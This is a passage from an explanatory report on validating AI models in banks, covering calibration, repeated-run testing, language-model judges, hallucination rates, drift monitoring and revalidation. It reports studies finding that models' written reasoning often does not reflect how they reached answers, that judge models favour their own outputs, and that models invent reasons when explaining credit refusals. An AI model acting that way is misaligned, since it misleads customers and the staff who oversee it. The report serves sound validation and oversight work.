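In the first stage, a logistic regression converts the score into the probability that a person would call the answer grounded. Suppose the fitted formula is 1/(1 + e^(6 − 8 × score)). Scores of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 then give probabilities of 23%, 50% and 77%.

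The second stage, conformal prediction, determines which of these probabilities are high enough to act on. For each answer in the second sample, the validator subtracts from 1 the regression's probability for the label the person chose. For 90% confidence, the validator then finds q, the value that about 90% of these differences are at or below. If q is 0.35, a label is credible when its probability is at least 0.65. The answer that scored 0.90 counts as grounded and the one that scored 0.60 as not grounded. For an answer that scored 0.75, neither label is credible, so a person should read it.

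The 90% guarantee applies to all answers together. If only 4% of answers are ungrounded, the procedure could misjudge every one of them and still be right 96% of the time. A bank that mainly wants to catch ungrounded answers should calculate a separate q from labelled examples of them. The guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the labelled ones, which may stop being true when the bank adds a product.

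Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the method with charts, including one that breaks down scores by topic to find weak spots. They report no error rates for their measures, so the paper does not show that the measures work well. Three of the five authors worked at H2O.ai, a company that sells AI software. The calibration is still worth adopting because it can be applied to any automatic score and requires the bank to measure how often that score differs from human judgment.

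### Testing by repeated runs

If a system gives a bad answer to a certain question with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one bad answer in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of a bad answer per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
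| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% |

If a model gives a bad answer to a question 1% of the time, a validator who asks the question once will miss the fault 99 times out of 100. If 40 customers ask it every day, the chance of at least one bad answer on a given day is 33%, and the bank can expect about 146 bad answers in a year.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, validate the whole set of answers a model gives over repeated runs. Garcia-Lorite works at the Spanish bank BBVA and Merino at the insurer VidaCaixa. In one experiment, they asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to rate the risk of a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The prompt's rules classed a debt-to-income ratio between 30% and 50% as medium risk, so the right answer for this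 borrower, at 40%, was "medium". They ran five wordings of the task at three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens), 100 times per combination.

The share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording of the prompt, and the wrong answers rated the borrower as high risk. Asking the model to review the ratio did not help, and some rewordings made the results worse. With one wording, every response ended with the right answer, but some began with "High risk" and changed to "Medium risk" after working through the figures. Software that read only the first line would have recorded those responses as high risk. The validator therefore has to test the code that extracts the answer as well as the model's output.

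Their other experiment, on music, is useful for testing controls. Asked for the best album ever, the model's answer was *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% of 50 runs at the highest temperature. When an earlier message said that the user disliked the album, the rate fell to 4%. The researchers measure a control's effectiveness as the proportion by which it reduces the rate of unwanted answers, here about 95%. When they put the same statement in the same message as the question, the album did not appear in any of 300 runs. A bank that instructs a chatbot never to quote an interest rate should expect the position of the instruction to matter too.

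The exact results apply to one small model, and the temperatures were higher than a bank would normally choose for classifying borrowers. Repeated runs also can't expose an error that the model makes every time. The same limit applies to one of the hallucination tests listed by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, which checks a model's answer against several regenerated answers.

Answers from repeated runs of the same question are correlated, like cases built from the same template. If the correlation between runs is 0.6, ten runs of each of 100 questions estimate the overall error rate about as precisely as 156 independent answers. To estimate that rate, the validator should therefore add questions rather than runs, and run a question many times only if a single wrong answer to it would be serious.

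### Using a language model as judge

A person would need about 670 hours to check 10,000 call summaries at four minutes each, so many developers have another language model do it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for summaries of financial texts. The judge, GPT-4.1, receives the source, a list of key facts and the summary, and checks for ten types of error, including wrong figures, reversed negations, facts about the wrong company and invented causes. The researchers run it twice and count a summary as faulty if either run finds an error.

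Combining the runs this way catches more errors but raises more false alarms. If each run caught 80% of faulty summaries and cleared 98% of sound ones, two independent runs would together catch 96% of the faulty summaries and clear 96% of the sound ones. Two runs of the same model are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. The instructions define a hallucination as a claim that the source contradicts or does not support. A summary that left out the lost job would therefore pass, so the bank needs a separate check for omissions.

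Models used as judges favour the response they see first, their own outputs, and fluent answers that contain factual errors, according to research reviewed in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026). Their reliability also varies with the wording of the question. Sudjianto and colleagues object that a judge may share the misconceptions of the model it assesses, and that a bank would be validating one opaque model with another. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark on US company filings in which models became worse at detecting hallucinations as the documents grew longer, which is a concern for hour-long calls.

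### Correcting the judge's count

A bank can correct for a judge's errors if it has measured them. Let q₁ be the share of unsupported summaries that the judge flags, q₀ the share of sound summaries that it clears, and θ the true share of unsupported summaries. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the judge flags a share p of all summaries, made up of true and false alarms:

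p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 5% of summaries, catches 80% of the unsupported ones and clears 98% of the sound ones. The estimated true rate of unsupported summaries is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.98 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.03/0.78, or about 3.8%. Of 10,000 summaries, about 385 are unsupported. The judge flags 308 of these and misses 77. It also flags 192 sound summaries, for a total of 500 flags.

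The estimate depends on how accurately q₀ and q₁ are measured, using summaries that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for error in those measurements. If the bank measured the judge on 100 unsupported and 200 sound summaries, the interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 6.0%. With 2,000 sound summaries instead of 200, it narrows to between 2.9% and 4.9%. Sound summaries matter more here because they are so common that a small error in q₀ changes the result a lot. Under the paper's rule for dividing a fixed number of labels, this bank should label about six sound summaries for every unsupported one.

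A bank that can label 2,100 summaries might not need the judge. If people read a random sample of that size and found 3.8% unsupported, the interval would be 3.1% to 4.8%, slightly narrower than with the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge improves on human labels alone, and this judge does not meet them. It would meet them if it correctly passed 99.5% of supported summaries instead of 98%. In their test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges met the conditions, but one judge did on an easier task.

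The judge is more attractive when the bank wants a new estimate every month and can reuse the old labels. The correction remains valid if the true rate changes, as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about reusing one calibration for several models, because their errors may differ. Suppose a new version of the summariser makes errors in 6% of summaries, but they are subtler and the judge catches only 60% of them. The judge flags about 5.5% of all summaries, including some correct ones, and the old correction gives an estimate of 4.5%, which is too low. The bank should therefore label some summaries from each new version.

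### Error rates in financial tasks

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The 230 tasks came from real requests, mostly in Chinese, and ranged from looking up a figure to planning investments. A claim counted as hallucinated if nothing in the record of the system's work supported it and outside evidence contradicted it.

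All 18 systems hallucinated. The share of responses with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 0.9%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to 47.0%. The share of individual claims that were hallucinated ranged from 0.03% to 2.38%. The response rates are higher because a long response contains many claims. At an error rate of 1% per claim, a response with 40 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. A bank should therefore ask whether a vendor's error rate refers to claims or responses.

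GPT-6 Astra's 0.9% is two responses out of 230, with an interval of about 0.2% to 3.1%. The rate also leaves out some kinds of error. The researchers treated a claim as grounded if the system had copied a wrong figure from a source, and 14.8% of GPT-6 Astra's claims were true but had no support in the record. Such a claim would be a fault in a call summary, which should contain only what the people on the call said.

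The harness affected the results almost as much as the model did. On a quality score out of 100, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranged from 71 to 89 depending on the harness. In a comparison of three models on three harnesses, the harness explained 28.6% of the variation in the rate of true but unsupported claims, while the model explained 8.8%. The model explained slightly more of the variation in quality than the harness did.

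Scoring responses only on whether they met the task's requirements would have hidden many errors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used with a harness called Pi, ranked first on that measure, but 41.7% of its responses contained a hallucinated claim, and it fell to fourth after fact-checking. Retrieval did not always prevent errors. Another system, Kimi K3, reported that a company's shares had risen 16.6% since January, although the data it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

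The researchers used a language model to check the claims, and its verdicts matched those of financial experts about 92% of the time, roughly as often as the experts matched each other. The tasks were harder and more open than summarising a call, but even on the simplest ones, an average of 12.2% of responses across all 18 systems contained a hallucination, compared with 19.6% on the most complex.

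A field test of a Korean financial chatbot, reported in *K-FinHallu* (2026), found a worse hallucination rate. Human assessors flagged errors in 960 of 2,265 responses. Experts examined 434 of these and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives an estimated hallucination rate of 21.9%. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the 526 that experts didn't examine were hallucinations, and 33.1% if all of them were. The paper doesn't name the model, so the result may not reflect current systems, but it shows that a deployed chatbot can do far worse than the best systems in a benchmark.

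*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) found that two versions of a model hallucinated figures substantially more often than the original after additional financial training. A bank should therefore compare a vendor's finance model with the general model it was built from.

### Whether stated reasons are reliable

A generative model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this for 16 models, mostly from 2025, by removing one step of the written reasoning at a time. If the answer stays the same without a step, that step was not necessary.

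For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of reasoning steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions. For Grok 4 in its reasoning mode, only 1.4% were necessary when it judged whether a text was positive or negative. Most general-purpose models wrote mostly unnecessary steps. The test may undercount the steps that mattered on easy tasks, because a model can work out a missing step again even though the original could have contributed to its answer. But the results differ so much between tasks that a bank can't assume a model's reasoning is reliable on loan files just because it was reliable on arithmetic.

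Banks may also want a language model to explain decisions made by another model, such as a credit score. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gave several models the SHAP values behind a decision and had them write explanations. Of the mistakes about the direction of an effect, 86% presented a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. For example, "no checking account" sounds bad but had counted in the applicant's favour in a German credit dataset, and models often reported it as a weakness. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support a refusal, models sometimes invented a reason.

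These errors affected women more often than men. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, named checking account status as the main factor regardless of the SHAP values. Checking account status was more often the main factor for men, so the model was right for 90% of men but only 65% of women. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) likewise finds that language models' explanations generally agree poorly with the credit model's reference explanation unless the prompt supplies the ranking of factors.

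In US lending, giving a wrong reason for refusing credit can break the law. Shanklin and colleagues cite the official interpretation of the rules, which requires the reasons in a refusal notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids the lender to leave out a principal reason. A bank can reduce the risk by having ordinary software select the reasons from the credit model and using the language model only to improve the wording. The validator can then check each notice against the selected reasons, which is far easier than judging whether an explanation is faithful.

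### Extending validation or relying on controls

Practitioners disagree about how much of this work should fall to model validation. Garcia-Lorite and Merino argue that validators should still ask how a model behaves in normal conditions, how sensitive it is to its inputs and what happens under stress. Bhattacharyya and colleagues likewise fit generative models into the existing reviews. On this view, a bank needs to add new measurements to model validation but doesn't need a new discipline, and its validators already have the independence and standing to stop a bad system.

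A bank can instead put most of its effort into limiting what each use of the model can do. Nobody can list every request that customers will type, and a supplier may replace the model soon after validation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also describe suitable controls, including trained users, software that permits only the approved task, preset prompts, output filters and expert review. The OCC framework tends towards this approach, since it bases risk on consequences and human oversight instead of technical sophistication.

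In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) extend model risk management to AI agents by adapting the formula for expected credit losses. They calculate expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times how far it spreads. They also prove that detection cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible, but the proof assumes that no review can intercept the action in time. If, for example, a bank holds every large payment for an hour while someone checks it, the assumption fails and the review may work. The result therefore applies mainly to actions that take effect at once.

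A bank that relies on controls still needs to measure errors. Suppose the bank uses the judge described above to filter its call summaries. In every 10,000 summaries, the filter would stop 308 of the 385 unsupported ones and let 77 through, while holding up 192 sound ones. The bank would need labelled summaries to know whether the filter catches 80% of errors or 30%. It would also need them to know how many errors staff catch when they check drafts. Some controls need less testing because they make a particular error impossible. If software inserts the early repayment charge from the bank's fee table, the model cannot misstate the figure, though the software may still pick the wrong row.

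How far validation can go depends mostly on how well the bank can predict what people will ask the system to do. The call summariser has one task, and the bank has recordings of the calls, so a random sample of labelled summaries is good evidence of how it will perform. The bank should validate it much as it would the complaint detector. Staff will keep finding new uses for a general drafting assistant, so there is no such sample for it, and the bank should rely mainly on restricting those uses and having someone responsible read each draft. The customer chatbot needs both testing and restrictions. Tests can establish how often it misstates a fee, but if it can also issue refunds, the bank should cap the amount in software that the model cannot change.

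## Approval, monitoring and revalidation

The validator of the complaint detector now has a design review, an estimate of recall and a list of failed tests. In the validation report, the validator uses these to recommend approving the model, approving it with limits or rejecting it. A different person or committee, which OSFI calls the model approver, normally makes the decision. OSFI expects riskier models to need approval from a higher level.

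### From findings to a decision

Busy approvers may read only the first page of the validation report, so that page should give the version tested, the permitted use, the result for each acceptance criterion, the most serious findings and anything the validator could not test. If it gives the detector's recall without the confidence interval, approvers will not know that the model may be missing its target.

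The hypothetical bank grades findings as high, medium or low. If the model fails a criterion or could cause serious harm that no control would stop, the finding is high and blocks approval. A medium finding allows use with limits and a deadline for the fix, while a low one can wait for the next release. The grade should depend on the harm to customers, not on how hard the fault is to fix. If the business wants to launch despite a high finding, the approver should accept the risk openly instead of asking the validator to lower the grade.

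The detector misses an estimated 3,200 complaints a year, which is within the limit of 4,000, but the true number could be as high as 4,400. Rejecting the detector would leave the bank with a keyword list that misses 20,000. The sensible decision is to approve it on condition that the bank uses it only on English emails and secure messages, and keeps labelling messages until it has a more precise estimate of recall. If the detector were replacing staff who read every message, the same results might justify rejection.

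### A finding for the complaint detector

A finding should contain enough detail for someone who joins the bank next year to check whether the developers have fixed the fault.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The detector misses complaints that describe a problem without any word of displeasure |
| Grade | Medium |
| Evidence | Nine of the 32 missed complaints in the test sample were of this kind. The detector also missed 14 of 50 new examples that two complaints handlers had labelled |
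| Effect | About 900 missed complaints a year (95% interval 480 to 1,700), mostly about late payments |
| Likely cause | The labelling instructions contain no example of such a message |
| Required action | The developers revise the instructions, relabel the training messages and retrain the model by 31 March |
| Control until then | Complaints staff also read unflagged messages about payments that score between 5% and 20%, about 8,000 a year |
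| Test for closing the finding | The new version flags at least 90% of fresh, secret examples, with no loss of recall on held-out messages |
| Owner | Head of complaints |

The extra reading is a compensating control, which reduces the harm from a fault without removing the fault. Five of the nine missed complaints scored between 5% and 20%, so careful readers could find about 500 of the 900 complaints missed each year.

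Another compensating control is an overlay, a rule that changes the model's output. For example, software could flag every message containing "ombudsman", whatever its score. The PRA expects banks to report results with and without such adjustments and to set criteria for removing them. If the rule catches 300 more complaints a year, recall rises from 92% to 92.75%, but the model itself is no better. The PRA also asks banks to consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness point to a flawed design.

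The PRA treats use of the detector before validation is complete as an exception, which should be temporary and supported by senior management. An expiry date makes the time limit easier to enforce. Unless the approver renews the permission, the software should send every message to complaints staff from that date. The Federal Reserve guidance also calls for telling the people affected about the model's limitations, which here means telling agents that an unflagged message may still be a complaint.

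### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Banks often rely on human review, but there is little direct evidence of how many model errors it catches. The Smarsh survey described earlier measured only what people say they do. Even a thorough reader can fail to notice that a fact is missing.

A bank can use known complaints to measure how many its reviewers catch, as suggested earlier for the unflagged queue. Suppose it mixes 200 of them into the messages that staff read under the finding above, and staff log 130. The catch rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 71%, so the control probably recovers about 325 complaints a year instead of 500. Staff should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which messages are test messages.

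The model's score can also influence the reviewer. To measure this, the bank can show the score to a random half of the reviewers and hide it from the rest. If reviewers who see a low score log fewer of the known complaints than those who see no score, the bank should remove the score from the screen.

The PRA's monitoring methods include analysing overrides, which are cases where people change a model's output. If agents correct only 1% of a model's call summaries, the summaries may be excellent or the agents may not be reading them. Adding summaries with known omissions would help the bank find out whether agents are reading them.

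According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework for examiners distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". Practical ability depends on the workload. If a chatbot has 2,000 conversations a day and each takes two minutes to read, a supervisor with seven hours can read about a tenth of them, often after the customer has left. Such review can reveal recurring faults, but it will not stop most wrong answers from reaching customers.

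Some participants in the Bank of England's roundtables thought agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop. An agent may take many small steps in a few seconds, and stopping for approval at each one would remove most of the benefit of using it. A bank can still require approval for the few steps that are hard to reverse, such as closing an account.

### Monitoring when labels arrive late or never

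After launch, the bank can easily track the detector's precision because staff read every flagged message. Recall is much harder to track. Some missed complaints come to light when the customer writes again or goes to an ombudsman. These cases help the bank discover new kinds of error, but they undercount the errors because many customers give up. The latest month will also look better than earlier ones because its missed complaints have had less time to surface.

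The bank therefore has to read a sample of unflagged messages. Leaving aside the extra reading under the finding, the detector misses 3,200 complaints among 943,200 unflagged messages a year, or about 0.34%. Staff must read about 2,950 messages to find ten missed complaints on average, which takes one person about 25 hours at 30 seconds per message. Finding ten would be consistent with about 1,700 to 5,900 missed complaints a year.

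A monthly sample of this size can reveal a large deterioration. Suppose the bank investigates whenever staff find 17 or more missed complaints in a month's sample. If the miss rate has not changed, this will happen in about 3% of months. If the miss rate doubles, the bank has a 78% chance of noticing in the first month. But if misses rise only to the limit of 4,000 a year, the chance is about 13%, so the bank should also add up the results over several months.

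### Random and risk-weighted sampling

A random sample gives every unflagged message the same chance of selection, while a risk-weighted sample has staff read a larger share of the messages most likely to be complaints, usually those scoring just below the threshold. The test results suggest how the two methods would compare.

| Score of unflagged message | Messages a year | Missed complaints | Random sample | Risk-weighted sample |
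|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 25,600 | 1,600 | about 80 messages, 5 complaints | 450 messages, 28 complaints |
| Below 5% | 917,600 | 1,600 | about 2,870 messages, 5 complaints | 2,500 messages, 4 complaints |

For the same amount of reading, the risk-weighted sample finds about three times as many missed complaints, which gives the developers more examples to learn from. To estimate the total, the validator has to scale up each group separately:

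M = Σ Nₕ · xₕ / nₕ

Here Nₕ is the number of messages in group h, nₕ is the number that staff read and xₕ is the number of complaints they find. The estimate is 25,600 × 28/450 + 917,600 × 4/2,500, or about 3,060. Multiplying the overall rate of 32 in 2,950 by the number of unflagged messages would give about 10,200, more than three times too high.

The typical error of the estimate falls by only about a fifth. Half of the missed complaints have scores below 5%, and finding them still means reading many routine messages. A bank should not stop sampling these low-scoring messages to save time, because the detector may give very low scores to unfamiliar complaints about a new product, and a sample of borderline messages would contain none of them.

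### Measuring changes in the text

Labelling messages is slow and expensive, so banks also monitor incoming messages for changes. Sudjianto and Zhang distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. An increase in messages about mortgages would be data drift. If the bank changed its policy to count suggestions as complaints, the same message would need a different label, which would be concept drift. Monitoring the messages alone cannot detect concept drift.

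A common measure of data drift is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the expected share of category i, usually from the validation sample, and aᵢ is its current share. Suppose current accounts, cards and loans made up 50%, 30% and 20% of messages during validation and now make up 40%, 30% and 30%. Current accounts contribute (−0.10) × ln(0.8), or 0.022, cards contribute nothing, and loans contribute 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.041. The PSI is about 0.06, below the usual alarm level of 0.1, even though the share of loans has grown by half.

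That change could cause the detector to miss many more complaints. Suppose complaints follow the same shares, and the detector catches 95% of those about current accounts and cards but only 80% of those about loans. Overall recall would fall from 92% to 90.5%, and the bank would miss 600 more complaints a year without setting off the alarm. The bank should therefore set separate limits for products on which the model is weak.

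PSI and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are different measures, although Sudjianto and Zhang treat PSI as another name for the divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two sets and cannot exceed 1. For the same change in products, it is about 0.01, so a bank that applied PSI's alarm level to it would almost never get an alarm.

Product shares do not capture changes in wording. For that, the bank can compare the embeddings of old and new messages. One measure that Sudjianto and Zhang describe is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

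MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

X and X′ are two random old messages, Y and Y′ are two random new ones, and k measures how similar two messages are. If the average similarity is 0.40 between old messages, 0.42 between new ones and 0.38 between an old and a new message, MMD² is 0.06. To check whether chance could explain this value, the validator can pool the old and new messages, split them at random many times and recalculate MMD² for each split.

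MMD is poor at detecting small new topics. If 1% of this month's messages are about a new product and nothing else has changed, MMD² is only one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all of them were about it, but at that rate the bank would receive 10,000 such messages a year. A more direct approach is to group each week's messages by similarity and look for groups that are growing quickly or have no close match in the training data. Complaints handlers can then label perhaps 100 messages from each of these groups and check whether the detector catches the complaints among them.

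A drift alarm does not show that the model has become worse. For example, annual tax statements may bring thousands of unusual but routine questions every spring. When performance does fall, Sudjianto and Zhang suggest matching new messages with similar ones from the development data and comparing the model's errors on the two sets. If the errors are similar, the inputs have probably changed. If the model does worse on the new messages, the correct labels may have changed, for instance because staff now apply the complaints policy differently.

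### Testing a new version

Software developers run regression tests after each change to check that existing features still work. A bank can rerun its behavioural tests for the same purpose whenever developers retrain the model or edit a prompt, or a vendor releases a new version.

Suppose the suite has 2,000 cases. After retraining, 30 cases that used to pass now fail and 20 that used to fail now pass.

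| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 1,850 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 20 | 100 |

The pass rate falls from 94% to 93.5%, which looks harmless. McNemar's test checks whether the difference could be due to chance, using only the cases on which the versions differ:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With b = 30 new failures and c = 20 new passes, the test statistic is (30 − 20)²/(30 + 20) = 2, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 16% of the time. The test assumes that the cases are independent, but cases from the same template are not.

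The validator should still read all 30 new failures. If 18 of them are complaints written by debt advisers, the new version probably has a specific fault, even though the 20 new passes offset most of the failures in the total. The bank should fix the fault before release if it affects many customers or a vulnerable group.

A prompted generative model may pass a test case on one run and fail it on the next, even if the version stays the same. The validator should therefore run the old version twice before comparing it with the new one. If about 25 cases change in each direction between those two runs, 30 new failures and 20 new passes with the new version are unremarkable, and the validator needs repeated runs to find the cases that have really become worse.

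Approving a material change requires more than passing the suite. The PRA expects banks to compare the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes, which for the detector means running both versions on recent labelled messages. In its roundtable slides, the PRA also recommended tracking the cumulative effect of small changes. Suppose the bank reviews only changes that lower recall by at least 0.5 percentage points. Five changes that each lower recall by 0.4 points would go unreviewed, but together they would reduce it from 92% to 90%. The bank should therefore compare each new version with the last fully validated one as well as with the version just before it.

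### What should trigger revalidation

Revalidation repeats enough of the original review to decide whether the approval still holds. The PRA notes that periodic revalidation is typically less detailed than the first validation. The following could trigger revalidation of the complaint detector.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model or change the threshold | Compare both versions on recent labelled messages and the behavioural suite |
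| The bank adopts a different encoder or vendor | Repeat the design review and the performance tests |
| The bank adds a product, channel or language | Label a sample of the new messages before extending the permitted use |
| The complaints policy changes | Relabel the test messages and update the expected results in the suite |
| Staff find too many missed complaints in a monthly sample | Read the misses, tighten controls and repeat the performance tests |
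| Messages drift beyond a set limit | Label some of the new messages before deciding whether to revalidate |

The bank should set numerical limits before launch. The PRA found that banks' policies often tied monitoring frequency to a model's tier but generally set no numerical limits. It warned that checking every six months may be too infrequent for a model that recalibrates itself. For self-learning models, OSFI expects each institution to set its own criteria for when a model has materially changed.

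US supervisors give banks more discretion over how often to validate models. The Federal Reserve guidance sets no fixed interval and lets the frequency depend partly on how often and how extensively the model changes. The OCC has told community banks that they do not have to validate models every year, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. OCC examiners will not criticise a bank solely for how often it validates if the approach suits the bank's risk profile.

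Annual revalidation is poorly suited to generative models that a bank rents from a supplier. If the supplier releases a new version every two months and a full validation takes ten weeks, each version is out of date before the validator finishes. Several participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread.

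The bank can test every new version on a fixed set of labelled messages and the behavioural suite, which takes days, and review the purpose, the labelling rules and the work of the staff once a year. The annual review is still useful because the people who decide whether a change is material often want to avoid the delay of a revalidation, so they may classify a material change as minor.

Revalidation works only if the bank knows when the model has changed. The bank should ask the supplier to keep the old version available while it tests the new one. It can also send the same 200 messages to the model every day and compare the answers. If an unannounced update changed 2% of answers, the bank would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one change. This check requires a model that otherwise gives the same answer to the same message.

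### When the model has to stop

Some failures leave no time for revalidation. The PRA suggests that banks consider approving a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, having a "kill switch" that turns the model off. Performance can degrade even after good testing, since no test could have included complaints about a product that did not yet exist. The PRA is therefore too sweeping when it calls degradation a consequence of poor testing during development.

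Switching off the detector can do more harm than leaving it on. The bank's old keyword list misses about 385 complaints a week, compared with 62 for the detector. Even if the detector's misses tripled, it would still catch more complaints than the list. Having staff read every message is a better fallback, but at 30 seconds each, a normal day's 2,740 messages would take about 23 hours. The bank needs to know in advance who would do this and how long they could keep it up.

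According to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), the Canadian regulator expects monitoring standards to include breach thresholds, contingency plans and escalation procedures. When a bank retires a model, it should tell everyone affected and watch for effects on other systems. For example, if managers use the detector's flags to decide how many complaints staff to schedule, a replacement that flags twice as many messages could leave the team short-staffed even if it catches more complaints.
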